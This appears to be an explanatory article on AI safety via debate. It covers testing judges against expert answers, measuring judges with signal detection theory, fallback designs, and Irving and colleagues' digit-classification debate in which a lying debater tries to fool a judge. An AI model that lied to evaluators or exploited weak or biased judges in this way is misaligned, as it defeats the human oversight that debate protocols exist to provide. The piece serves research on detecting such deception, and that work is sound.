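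The test has to be repeated as the debaters change, and it assumes that the experts are right. Many important questions have no known answers. A reader of the 2025 post raised this problem, and one reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes give better answers to compare against. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where answers are available, but accept that the results may not carry over to other fields.

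Researchers also need to choose the right measure of a judge's performance, because accuracy can be misleading. If nine arguments in ten are sound, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they say yes. With this method, this judge would score zero for telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

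Another reply is that a system can fall back on safer behaviour when an assumption fails. The 2025 debate protocol assumes that small changes in the probabilities of the claims won't change the conclusion much. A conclusion based on two-thirds of all studies meets this condition, because it still holds if a few studies turn out to be flawed. A long argument that depends on every step being correct may not meet it. When the condition fails, Alice may lose even though she is right, but the protocol still protects against false arguments. Buhl and colleagues describe this as returning no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

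A fallback needs a trigger, however. Software can detect that an argument is fragile or that a judge is unsure. In the 2026 experiment with human judges, highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than less confident ones, which a developer could discard. But a mistake that everybody makes confidently would pass this filter. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of question that people are likely to get systematically wrong, which helps only with biases that somebody has already recognised.

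An imperfect model can also be good enough to compare designs, even if it can't give a trustworthy error rate. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which handwritten digit was in a picture. The judge, a third program, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the lying debater could change its answer during the game, and 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit at the start.

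The comparison gives a reason to make debaters commit to an answer in advance, since a liar who can't change her answer has fewer ways to avoid being caught. But the 88.9% figure is not an estimate of how often people will detect a lie. To find out whether the advantage is as large with human judges, researchers would have to run debates with and without this rule, using debaters trained to fool the people judging them.
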